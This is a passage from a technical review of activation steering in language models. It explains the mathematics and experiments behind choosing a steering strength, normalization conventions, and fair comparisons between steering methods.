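Editing the whole prompt brought in the concept most strongly but gave the lowest overall scores. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that such edits break the output at low strengths. Editing two tokens at each end of the prompt worked best overall, and adding more didn't help. Both numbers in each cell are the best from a search and may come from different training settings, so a single vector may not have achieved both.

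A larger test, with 500 concepts for the Gemma models and 100 for Qwen, produced the same ranking with smaller gaps. With the same training objective and jointly trained strength, prompt-only vectors scored 0.758, 0.859 and 1.049 in the three models, compared with 0.736, 0.821 and 0.919 for vectors added to every token. Written instructions scored 0.698, 1.075 and 1.060, still clearly better than either kind of vector in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

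The difference in side effects was much larger. On a short version of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Gemma 2 9B solved 93% without steering, 68% with prompt-only vectors and 9% with vectors added at every token. For Qwen, the figures were 97%, 78% and 7%. Prompt-only vectors preserved more of Gemma's accuracy partly because they steered it less. On these prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long, their overall steering score was 0.49, compared with 0.64 for vectors at every token. In Qwen, the prompt-only vectors also steered better, scoring 1.04 compared with 0.75, so weaker steering doesn't explain the smaller loss of accuracy.

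Bao and colleagues warn that a vector made for steering every token can't simply be moved to a few prompt tokens, because the best direction is different and the strength needs a new search. Zhu and Zhu moved difference-of-means vectors to a single token, with a new search for strength, and kept much of the effect. The tasks may explain the difference. A reply that opens with a refusal or a polite phrase tends to continue that way, but the opening of an ordinary answer doesn't naturally lead to the Golden Gate Bridge. One could test this by adding untrained vectors at a few prompt tokens for Bao and colleagues' concepts, with a new search for strength for each.

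## What mathematical analysis predicts about steering strength

Researchers usually find a steering strength by trial and error, but a few papers derive how a model's output should change as the strength α increases. In the most detailed derivation, the probability of the target concept as a whole keeps rising, while the probability of most individual words rises and then falls. At small strengths, the harm to the model's predictions grows with the square of α. These results hold exactly only in a very simple model, but real models show much of the same pattern.

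### A language model without layers

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, divide the vocabulary into groups that don't overlap and treat each group as a concept. In their illustration, one concept is the lowercase letters a, b and c, another is the same letters in uppercase, and a third is three Greek letters. A context, meaning the text so far, contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token can come from any concept. Each token has two possible probabilities, a higher one when the context belongs to its concept and a lower one when it doesn't. The contexts "aab" and "bba" therefore lead to the same predictions.

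The model stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. It has no attention and no layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so that the model's predictions match the frequencies in its training data exactly. A small version they trained came very close, with a loss of 1.3318 against a minimum of about 1.3317.

The steering vector v is the usual difference of means, computed from contexts that belong to the target concept and contexts that don't.

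### Why steering multiplies probabilities

Since the model only multiplies by W, adding αv to h adds αWv to the logits. Wv is the average of the logits over the positive contexts minus their average over the negative ones. In a perfectly trained model, a token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and the constants have no effect on the final probabilities. Steering therefore raises the logit of token z by αM(z), where

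M(z) = mean of log p(z | positive context) − mean of log p(z | negative context)

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the log-odds of the token, though it compares probabilities, not odds. If a token has probability 0.08 after every positive context and 0.01 after every negative one, M(z) is log 8, or about 2.08.

To turn logits into probabilities, the model exponentiates them and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives

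p(z, α) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

Before the rescaling, steering multiplies the weight of the token with M = log 8 by 8 at α = 1 and by 64 at α = 2.

Tokens in the target concept always have a positive M, and all other tokens have an M of zero or below. M is zero for a token whose concept doesn't appear in the negative contexts, so the choice of negative examples determines which other tokens steering directly pushes down.

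### An example with three words

Suppose a researcher steers toward joy and the model is about to finish the sentence "I am". Without steering, it gives "ecstatic" a probability of 0.1, "glad" 0.3 and "here" 0.6, and the three words have M values of 2, 1 and 0. Steering at α = 1 multiplies each probability by e^M, which gives weights of 0.1 × e² = 0.74, 0.3 × e = 0.82 and 0.6. Dividing these by their total, 2.15, gives the new probabilities of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28.

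| α | ecstatic | glad | here | Joy in total | Average M | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.59 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.85 | 2.35 |

The probability of "glad" rises and then falls as steering strength increases, even though the total probability of joyful words keeps rising. Steering keeps raising the weight of "glad", but it raises the weight of "ecstatic" faster, and the probabilities have to add up to 1.

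### Where a word peaks

Differentiating the formula for p(z, α) shows exactly when a word turns:

dp/dα = p(z, α) × (M(z) − average M)

The average M is taken over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token's probability rises with α while its M is above this average, and peaks when the two are equal. The average also rises with α, at a rate equal to the variance of M, because steering shifts probability toward tokens with a high M. Once the average passes a token's M, that token's probability keeps falling, so it has a single peak. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probability always rises, and those with the lowest, whose probability always falls.

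In the example, the average M reaches 1 when "ecstatic" and "here" are equally likely. That happens at α = ½ log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.90, where the probability of "glad" peaks at 0.38.

The average depends on the prompt, so the peak does too. On a prompt where "ecstatic" starts at 0.01 and "here" at 0.69, "glad" peaks at α = 2.12. On a joyful prompt where "ecstatic" starts at 0.5 and "here" at 0.2, it peaks at α = −0.46, so any positive steering makes "glad" less likely. M is the same on all three prompts, and only the starting probabilities differ.

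Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, on any one prompt, the probability of every word outside the target concept peaks at a lower α than that of every word inside it. A word outside the concept can therefore become more likely before it declines. Suppose a gloomy prompt gives a probability of 0.70 to a gloomy word (M = −2), 0.25 to a neutral one (M = 0) and 0.05 to a joyful one (M = 2). The average M starts at −1.3, below the neutral word's 0, so the neutral word gains at first. Its probability peaks at 0.40 when α = 0.66. Weak steering away from gloom can thus make the text neutral before stronger steering makes it joyful.

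### The concept as a whole

To get the probability of a concept, P, add up the probabilities of its tokens. For the target concept, the logarithm of P/(1 − P) rises with α at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. Since M is positive inside and at most zero outside, this rate is always positive. In formula form,

P(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r − ν(α)))

Here r is the log of P/(1 − P) without steering, and ν(α) is the integral of that rate from 0 to α. The curve is S-shaped, flat where P is near 0 or 1 and steepest in between. It isn't quite the standard logistic curve, because the rate changes with α. In the three-word example, the rate is 1.25 at α = 0 and 1.71 at α = 2.

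A concept whose tokens all have a lower M than every other token declines steadily. A concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest M fades to a probability of zero in both directions. (In their discussion of this result, Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that such a concept returns to its unsteered probability, but their formula and proof give zero.)

### What steering costs

The measure of harm is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, where p is the probability the model gave each of them. Lower is better. For small α,

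rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½ α² × (variance of M, averaged over contexts)

The formula has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum, where the slope is zero. In the three-word example, the variance of M is 0.45, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.225 at α = 1 and 0.90 at α = 2. The exact values in the table are 0.27 and 1.11, so the approximation is too low at both strengths.

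Weak steering does little harm relative to its benefit because the benefit grows in proportion to α at first, while the harm grows with α². In the example, raising α from 0.1 to 1 increases the gain in joy about tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.32, but increases the harm more than a hundredfold.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes the model worse overall. This follows for a perfectly trained model, on average over its own training data, but steering toward joy should still improve its predictions on joyful stories. The conclusion doesn't follow for chat models, because later training has moved them away from the minimum loss on ordinary web text.

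*Why Steering Works* (2026) reports the same tradeoff across several steering methods but explains it differently. It attributes the decline in output quality mainly to steering that pushes activations outside the region where the model can produce valid text. In the simplified model, which has no such region, all the harm comes from shifting probability between tokens. Both mechanisms could operate in a real model.

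### Very large strengths in a real transformer

In the simplified model, nothing limits the cost, which eventually grows in proportion to α. A real transformer behaves differently because it normalizes the final activation before computing the logits. If a researcher adds αv at some layer, the logits become

logits = W × normalize(h + αv + R(α))

where R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Each of those layers normalizes its own input, so R(α) stays within fixed bounds however large α gets. Eventually αv is far longer than h and R(α) together, and the logits approach W × normalize(v), which doesn't contain the prompt at all.

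For example, suppose two prompts give opposite activations, (0,10) and (0,−10), and v is (1,0). We ignore R(α), add αv to each activation, and scale the results to length 1. At α = 1, the activations become (0.10,0.995) and (0.10,−0.995), which are still almost opposite. At α = 100, they become (0.995,0.10) and (0.995,−0.10), which are nearly the same.

At this point the model makes the same prediction whatever the prompt, so its cross-entropy levels off at a high value. The proof assumes the researcher adds the vector at every token. If the researcher adds it only at the last prompt token, the same argument applies to the first word of the reply but not to later words, because their own activations are unedited.

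### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered toward 12 concepts: eight moods and traits (such as joy, evil and lying), three topics (math, coding and medicine), and sycophancy. For each vector, they averaged activations over 500 generated texts that showed the concept and 500 negatives. In the main experiments, the negatives were texts the model wrote from an empty prompt. They added the vector at every token of the prompt, usually at a middle layer.

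For single words, they plotted how the probabilities of the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200 changed as steering strength increased to that value. Most rose and then fell, while a few kept rising, as predicted. The pattern also appeared when they built vectors from only 10 pairs of texts, scaled them to length 1 or edited only the last token. However, this test isn't very demanding, because any word that becomes likely at some strength and then loses to another has to rise and fall, whatever the mechanism. The predicted order of the peaks would be a more informative test, but these plots provide little evidence about it because tokens chosen for being likely under strong steering are mostly words related to the concept.

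The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens come to dominate the output. In the simplified model, they are the tokens with the highest M. In real models, this generally held for steering at the last layer but not at a middle layer, where most steering is done.

To test whole concepts, they sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength, and a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, decided whether each reply expressed the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped, as predicted, but the appendix calls the prediction only partially verified, "more often true than false". Early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and lying gave messier results than joy. At some strengths, the most likely token was a hyphen or a full stop, and the reply turned into punctuation.

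Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. In Gemma 3 1B steered toward evil, the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. This looks like the rise and fall that the theory predicts for single words, with loosely related words peaking before the most closely related ones. A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of the early rise, but the researchers wrote it after seeing the dip, so the cleaner curve is not independent confirmation.

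The original judge prompt also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a reply that made no sense. A curve near 1 can therefore mean that the model is repeating "horrifying" over and over. Such curves show whether the concept is present, not whether the strength is usable. (Experiments that measure the usable range are the subject of the next section.)

Cross-entropy matched the predictions most clearly. On a million tokens of web text, it followed a U shape in all the models, with its minimum near α = 0, and leveled off at large strengths. This held for chat models too, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it for them.

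### Two other derivations

Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe their work as the first theoretical analysis of steering strength, but Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, had derived similar curves two years earlier. They score behavior by B, the probability of an aligned answer minus that of a misaligned one. If steering moves the final activation in a direction that separates the two kinds of answer, then

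B(α) ≥ tanh(kα + arctanh B(0))

where k depends on the model and on how cleanly the direction separates the answers. The right-hand side is another S-shaped curve. With k = 1, a model that starts at B = −0.5 is certain to have reached zero by α = 0.55, while one that starts at −0.99 may need 2.65. For the model's other abilities, they assume that steering adds random noise to the logits of unrelated questions. This leads to an upper bound on the probability of a correct answer, which falls with α² near zero.

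In Llama 2 13B, a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of B for all the behaviors tested, with a moderate loss of accuracy on knowledge questions. The curves had the predicted shape but were steeper than estimated. Fitting k to the results gave values from 0.5 to 3, whereas estimating it from the activations gave values between 0.1 and 0.4. The steeper curves are consistent with the analysis, which gives only a lower bound on steepness, but a bound this loose is of little help in choosing α.

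Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering as a change in how strongly the model believes that a concept applies. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, and the steering vector shifts the starting belief:

log(P/(1 − P)) = aα + b + (evidence from the examples)

Suppose a = 2 and b = −4. Without examples, the target behavior becomes more likely than not once α exceeds 2. If the examples contribute 3, that threshold drops to 0.5. Near the threshold, a small change in steering strength or a few more examples can change the model's behavior abruptly.

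They tested this on yes-or-no questions about personas, such as a psychopathic one, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. They fitted the formula to averages over many questions, so the result is weak evidence about any single question. The formula held only for strengths from −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

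### Where real models break the assumptions

Few concepts are sets of words. A sentence can be evil without containing an evil word, and the word "cold" can appear in a weather report or a description of a murder. Real prompts also mix concepts, and a real model has to handle prompts it never saw in training, while the simplified model covers only contexts from its training data. The theorems describe one token at a time, but in a real reply each steered token becomes part of the context for the next.

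The most important assumption for choosing α is that M(z) is the same on every prompt. It implies that the gap between two tokens' logits changes linearly with α, with the same slope for every input. In real models, that slope (Tan and colleagues' steerability) differs between inputs and can be negative. The simplified model can explain why one prompt needs more steering than another, but not why the slope varies or why the same vector shifts the gap the wrong way on some inputs. In a real model, the layers after the edit respond differently to different prompts, so the shift in each logit also depends on the prompt.

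### Choosing a strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a search in two steps:

1. Raise α until the output clearly breaks down, either because a few tokens take nearly all the probability or because the model stops responding to the prompt. Call this strength α*.
2. Between 0 and α*, choose the strength at which the concept is most present while the loss of quality stays within a set budget, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

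The second step is easy in the simplified model because the concept's probability and the quantity the budget limits both rise steadily for positive α. The best choice is therefore the largest α within the budget. In the three-word example, a budget that allows a rise of 0.3 gives an α of about 1.06, which raises joy's probability to 0.74. In a real model, the concept's curve may dip, so a researcher has to test several strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues don't compare the procedure with an ordinary sweep, and they leave the researcher to set the budget and define a breakdown.

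It also gives one strength for all prompts, but prompts may need different strengths. Reaching a joy probability of 0.9 in the three-word example requires α = 1.79. On a prompt where "ecstatic" starts at 0.01, "glad" at 0.03 and "here" at 0.96, it requires α = 3.33. If the text breaks down at α = 3, no single strength works for both prompts. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) proves a general version of this result for a simplified model of diffusion language models.

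An alternative to a fixed α is to set it for each input. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, adjust the strength by input and layer, steering strongly only when they detect the unwanted behavior. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes activations as clustering in basins and chooses α so that each steered activation lands at the deepest point of a neighboring basin. When steering English text toward Chinese, this worked better than a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 activations from Wikipedia, and its advantage was larger on text unlike the tuning data. Even the best possible strength for each case sometimes failed, mainly because no strength could make the model switch languages partway through a word.

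## Steering experiments that vary normalization and strength

A steering strength of 5 can have no visible effect in one model and make another produce gibberish. Many researchers therefore state strength as a fraction of the activation's norm, which makes experiments easier to compare. But the same fraction can still have different effects, and the range of strengths that change the text without ruining it can be narrow.

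### Why the same strength can be a different push

The effect of an added vector depends on its length relative to the activation's length. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 8 turns an activation of length 10 by 39 degrees, but turns one of length 100 by less than 5 degrees.

Activation lengths differ even within one model. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, measured them in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the opening lines of *Moby Dick* and found that the average length was roughly equal to the layer number. A vector of length 5 would therefore have a relative strength of about 0.6 at layer 8 and 0.17 at layer 30. A layer sweep with a vector of fixed length mixes the effect of the layer with the effect of relative strength, which is why Wang and colleagues kept the relative strength constant in theirs. Raw differences of means may partly compensate, because the differences between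 activations also tend to grow with depth, but they may not grow at the same rate as the activations.

### How differences cancel

The length of the steering vector also depends on how well the examples agree. If the differences between the paired activations in CAA point in different directions, they partly cancel and their average, the steering vector, is short. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, expresses this as an inequality. Call the differences Δ₁ to Δₙ and their average s. Joined end to end, the differences form a path, and the straight line from its start to its finish can't be longer than the path itself:

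‖Δ₁ + … + Δₙ‖ ≤ ‖Δ₁‖ + … + ‖Δₙ‖

Dividing both sides by n gives ‖s‖ ≤ mean ‖Δ‖, or

mean ‖Δ‖ / ‖s‖ ≥ 1

Braun reaches the same result through Jensen's inequality, which holds for any convex function, including length. The ratio of the differences' average length to the length of their average is 1 only if all the differences point in the same direction. For example, (3,4) and (3,−4) both have length 5, but their average is (3,0), which has length 3, so the ratio is 1.67. The differences (3,4) and (−3,−4) average to zero and leave no steering vector.

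Braun calculated this ratio at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat for 36 of the behaviors Tan and colleagues studied, using 500 pairs for each. It was near 2 for the behaviors easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. At α = 1, the added vector is therefore about half as long as a typical difference for the easiest behaviors and less than a quarter as long for the hardest. The differences also tended to be longer for the easier behaviors.

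Comparing behaviors at the same raw α thus gives the hardest ones the weakest push, which probably accounts for some of the gap in average effect. The weaker push doesn't explain why steering moves some inputs the wrong way, which Braun attributes mainly to the disagreement in direction.

Scaling all the vectors to the same length makes them move the activations by the same distance, but it magnifies errors in the shorter ones. Suppose two vectors have lengths 3 and 1, and each contains a random error of length 0.3 from averaging a limited number of examples. After scaling both to length 3, the error is still 0.3 in the first vector but 0.9 in the second. The original length is therefore worth reporting even when the experiment uses normalized vectors.

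### Ways to set the scale

The table lists the main conventions. In the formulas, v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, m is the average activation length at the layer, and u is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to v̂. The last column shows each convention's result when its number is set to 0.6, with h = (0,10), v = (3,0) and m = 20.

| Convention | Steered activation | Result at 0.6 |
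|---|---|---|
| Raw vector | h + αv | (1.8, 10) |
| Unit vector | h + αv̂ | (0.6, 10) |
| Fraction of the layer's average length | h + c m v̂ | (12, 10) |
| Fraction of each token's length | h + c‖h‖v̂ | (6, 10) |
| Adding, then rescaling to the original length | ‖h‖ (h + αv̂) / ‖h + αv̂‖ | (0.6, 9.98) |
| Rotation to a set angle | ‖h‖ (γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) u) | (6, 8) |
| Clamping | h + (k − h·v̂) v̂ | (0.6, 10) |

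Scaling steering vectors to unit length makes them comparable at the same layer, but not across layers or models. Setting the vector's length to a fraction of the layer's average activation length corrects for differences between layers and models, but a token with an unusually short activation is still changed more relative to its length. Scaling the vector by each token's own activation length removes that difference.

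In a rotation, γ is the cosine of the final angle between the activation and the steering vector, so γ = 1 aligns them and γ = 0 makes them perpendicular. Clamping sets the activation's component along the vector, h·v̂, to a fixed value k, so a token already at that value doesn't change. When the vector comes from a sparse autoencoder, researchers usually clamp the autoencoder's activation for that feature instead.

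Adding a vector at relative strength c to an activation at right angles to it produces an activation whose cosine with the vector is c/√(1 + c²). Relative strengths of 0.5 and 1 give cosines of 0.45 and 0.71. Readers can use this formula to compare papers that add vectors with papers that rotate activations.

### How much activation lengths vary

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured activation lengths in seven open models, at three quarters of each model's depth. They used ten collections of text, including news, fiction, scientific papers and code. The table gives the standard deviation of the lengths as a percentage of the average length for four of the models.

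| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before chat training | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 53% | 100% | 21% |

At the last prompt token, a vector of fixed length has nearly the same relative strength on every prompt in the Llama and Qwen models. In Gemma, an activation one standard deviation above the average length is more than three times as long as one that is one standard deviation below, so the same vector has less than a third of the relative strength on the longer activation. The variation in length in Gemma ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's activations vary more because it applies normalization at different points from the other models.

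The very high figures for all prompt tokens in Llama and Qwen come largely from the first token, whose activation can be far longer than the rest and distort a layer's average. If a prompt has one activation of length 500 and 19 of length 10, the average is 34.5. A vector half as long as this average has length of about 17, or 1.7 times the length of an ordinary activation in that prompt. A researcher who sets strength by the layer's average can avoid this by leaving out the first token or using the median. Two papers that both report "half the average activation norm" may also have averaged over different tokens.

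### A trend with model size that disappeared

Differences in scale can affect a study's conclusions as well as its choice of α. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered five Qwen3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) toward concepts such as Paris. They first used a common set-up: a raw difference of means, the same coefficient and relative depth for every model, and the probability of the first target word as the measure of success. The effect grew with every increase in model size, so larger models appeared easier to steer.

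However, the raw vector was 12% to 27% as long as the activation, with no clear relation to model size. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with vectors set to a fraction of the activation's length. They chose the layer and fraction using some of their 24 concepts and tested them on the others. They also changed the measure to the log probability of words for the target, such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", minus that of words for a paired concept, such as Tokyo. Steering still worked in all five models, but the trend with model size was no longer significant. The effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73).

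Wu and colleagues attribute the original trend to the combination of raw units, the measure and the fixed settings, not to the raw vectors alone. In a further test, they kept the new measure and tried both raw and normalized vectors, each with fixed settings and with settings chosen on other concepts. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. Even raw vectors at fixed settings had a slope of 0.22 with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62, so changing the measure was enough to remove the significance. The uneven vector lengths can't explain the original trend by themselves, because they went up and down between models while the effect rose steadily.

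The new result is also weak evidence that model size makes no difference, as they acknowledge. The average effects, from the smallest model to the largest, were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. The reported interval reflects variation between concepts, not between models. The slope of a line fitted to these five averages has a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 4 per doubling of model size, which is consistent with a large rise or a large fall.

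Even with normalized vectors, fixed settings worked much better in some models than in others. When Wu and colleagues steered two thirds of the way up each model with a vector as long as the activation, the share of concepts that passed all their tests ranged from 0.25 to 0.88 across models. With settings chosen on other concepts, the share ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. Every model did best at a depth of about 0.8, so the fixed layer was too early for all of them. That depth is later than the best layers in most of the free-text experiments described earlier, perhaps because Wu and colleagues scored the probability of listed words instead of free text.

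Wu and colleagues warn that steering two models at the same relative strength may not affect them equally. One model can be more sensitive to changes in that direction or have more layers after the edit that can respond to it. Normalization makes the sizes of the edits comparable, but researchers still have to measure their effects.

### Whether preserving length keeps the text stable

Adding a steering vector usually lengthens the activation as well as changing its direction. Some researchers rotate the activation instead, because they think a concept depends only on direction and that keeping the original length protects the quality of the generated text.

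Aparin and Gaintseva's tests supported the first part of this theory. They trained probes on whole activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the length alone. For truthfulness in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, these probes were 81.6%, 81.1% and 53.8% accurate, so scaling barely reduced accuracy, and the probe trained on length alone did little better than guessing. Results for sentiment and toxicity were similar.

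To test the second part, they compared several kinds of edit that aim for the same cosine with the steering vector. In the toy example, reaching a cosine of 0.6 by addition requires a vector of length 7.5. This changes the activation from (0,10) to (7.5,10) and increases its length from 10 to 12.5. Rotating to the same cosine gives (6,8) and keeps the length at 10. The two edited activations point in the same direction and differ only in length.

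Aparin and Gaintseva applied the edits at every token and tried target cosines from 0.1 to 0.7. They measured the harm with perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. They also tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

Some of the edits used one strength for all tokens, set so that the average cosine reached the target. Adding a vector gave very similar results with and without rescaling to the original length. Rotating every token by the same angle also preserved the length but led to much higher perplexity at high targets, so preserving the length was not enough to keep the model stable.

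Other edits brought every token to exactly the target cosine. At high targets, rotation raised perplexity much more and lowered MMLU scores more than addition did, although both produced the same direction. Aparin and Gaintseva then multiplied the rotated activations by a factor of 0.9 to 1.2. At a cosine of 0.7, a factor of 1.2 made perplexity about 1.8 times lower than strict rotation did, while scores for the target behavior stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across the factors. The best factor may be above 1.2, the largest they tried.

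They suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information alongside the concept. This is hard to reconcile with how layers work, because multiplying an activation by 1.2 doesn't change the proportions of its contents, and the next layer's normalization removes the extra length. The length could instead matter because each later layer adds its output to the activation. The same output changes a long activation's direction less than a short one's, so the extra length may limit the damage from later layers that respond badly to the edit.

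Rescaling activations to their original length made little difference when all tokens got the same added vector, but a large difference when each token had its own steering strength. The first token might explain this. In Llama and Qwen, its activation is so long that adding an ordinary steering vector barely changes its direction, whereas an edit that sets the angle turns it as far as any other token's. Many later tokens attend strongly to the first one, so a large change there could disturb the whole text. Repeating the comparison with the first token left unedited would test this explanation.

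### The usable range in one model

Louapre tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic steered its model Claude to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge constantly. He steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct toward the Eiffel Tower instead. The steering vector came from a sparse autoencoder and had length 1. He added it to every token at layer 15, and a judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on concept mention, instruction following and fluency.

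On 50 prompts, steering strengths below 5 had almost no effect. Between 5 and 10, the model mentioned the tower more often, but followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently. At higher strengths, it stopped mentioning the tower and produced strings such as "E E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, slightly more than half the typical activation length at that layer.

By the conversion above, this relative strength corresponds to a cosine of about 0.5. The target of 0.7 at which Aparin and Gaintseva saw severe damage corresponds to a relative strength of about 1. The two studies roughly agree on the strength at which steering becomes damaging, although they used different layers and concepts. But half the activation's length is not a general rule. Wang and colleagues' emotion vectors worked at about a tenth of the activation's length. Turner and colleagues' anger vector was far longer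 than the activation, but they added it to only a few prompt tokens.

Louapre then tested the best strength on 400 new prompts. The average ratings were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. He combined the three ratings for each reply using their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. The combined score averaged 0.44 with steering and 1.67 with a written instruction to mention the tower.

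The average ratings make steering look more reliable than it was. A reply with no zeros has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at most 44% of replies had no zeros. Even at the best strength, at least 56% scored zero on at least one of the three criteria.

Choosing a steering strength is difficult partly because different prompts need different strengths. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 but wrote repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 but clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

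Anthropic reported using strengths of 5 to 10 times the highest value it observed for a feature. For the Eiffel Tower feature, that value was 4.77, so this rule would give strengths of 24 to 48. In Louapre's trials, strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish, and the best strength was only 1.8 times the highest observed value. Scaling by a feature's maximum therefore didn't carry over between these models either.

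The usable range also depends on the sampling settings. Less random sampling, combined with a penalty for repeating words, made the steered replies more fluent without reducing mentions of the tower. Two papers that sample differently could therefore find different usable ranges for the same vector.

### Adding or clamping

Louapre also tried clamping the feature at 8.5 instead of adding 8.5. The model mentioned the tower more, and the other ratings didn't get worse. He notes that AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, had found clamping less effective than adding in Gemma models, and suggests that the difference may come from the model or the concept.

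In a standard sparse autoencoder, a feature's value can't be negative. Clamping a feature at 8.5 therefore adds 8.5 when the feature is inactive and less when it is already active, so a stronger push can't explain why clamping works better than adding 8.5 every time. Adding may do worse because the feature becomes active on its own once the reply has mentioned the tower, and another 8.5 then pushes it too far. Louapre considers this explanation but also suggests that clamping may counteract other features that suppress the concept.

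The experiment does not unfairly favor clamping, because Louapre had chosen 8.5 as the best strength for adding. But it covers one concept in one model, and AxBench used different models, concepts and autoencoders. Testing both methods at a range of strengths on the same concepts in Llama and Gemma would show whether the difference in models explains the disagreement.

### Strengths that vary from token to token

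All the conventions in the table apply one rule to every token. A written instruction seems to affect tokens less evenly. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) had models write replies under an instruction, then ran the same replies through the model with and without the instruction and subtracted the activations token by token. In Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction to be sycophantic strongly changed the activations at some tokens and barely changed them at others. Neither a vector of constant length nor one scaled only by the length of each activation can reproduce this pattern.

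They therefore trained a small model to set the strength from the activation itself:

h′ = h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × v

Training sets the weights w, the number b and the vector v, while α remains a single control for overall strength. If w·h + b is −1 at one token and 2 at the next, steering leaves the first token's activation unchanged and adds 2αv to the second's. Training adjusts w, b and v so that the steered activations resemble those an instruction produces, or so that the model becomes more likely to write the instructed reply.

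Heyman and Vandeputte report that this method beat existing steering methods on three benchmarks, especially when they controlled for coherence. Both the direction of the vector and the varying strength could contribute to the gain. Comparing the method with constant-strength steering along the same trained vector would separate the two effects.

### Comparing methods across a range of strengths

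A dose-response curve plots effect against strength. Two methods' curves can differ so much that comparing the methods at one strength is misleading. In the following invented example, "effect" is the percentage of replies that show the target behavior and "coherence" is the percentage that are readable.

| Strength | Effect of A | Coherence of A | Effect of B | Coherence of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
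| 1 | 20% | 95% | 10% | 98% |
| 2 | 45% | 85% | 25% | 95% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 45% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | 60% | 80% |

At a strength of 1, method B has half the effect of method A. At 3, it has three quarters of the effect, and at 4 it has twice as much. The ratio changes with strength because B needs a higher strength to reach each level of effect, and A's effect has already peaked before B's matches it.

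A fairer comparison requires the same minimum share of readable replies from both methods. If that minimum is 80%, A can go up to a strength of about 2.2, where its effect is about 48%, and B can go up to 4, where its effect is 60%. B is the better method at this level of coherence, although it was weaker than A at three of the four strengths.

A binary search can find the matching strengths without a full sweep. For A, the researcher starts with a range from 0 to 4 and tests the middle. At 2, coherence is 85%, so the limit is higher. At 3, it is 60%, so the limit is between 2 and 3, and the next test is at 2.5. Each test halves the range. This works only if coherence falls steadily as strength rises. With few prompts, chance variation can also make the search pick the wrong half of the range.

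Aparin and Gaintseva used a binary search to match methods on average cosine instead of coherence. This equalizes how far the methods turn the activations, but not necessarily how much they change behavior. At a cosine of 0.5, for example, rotation gave the highest scores for the target behavior of all the methods they compared. They therefore also plotted the gain in target behavior against the rise in perplexity to show how much harm each method does for a given benefit. Zhu and Zhu set a similar budget but measured harm by accuracy instead of coherence.

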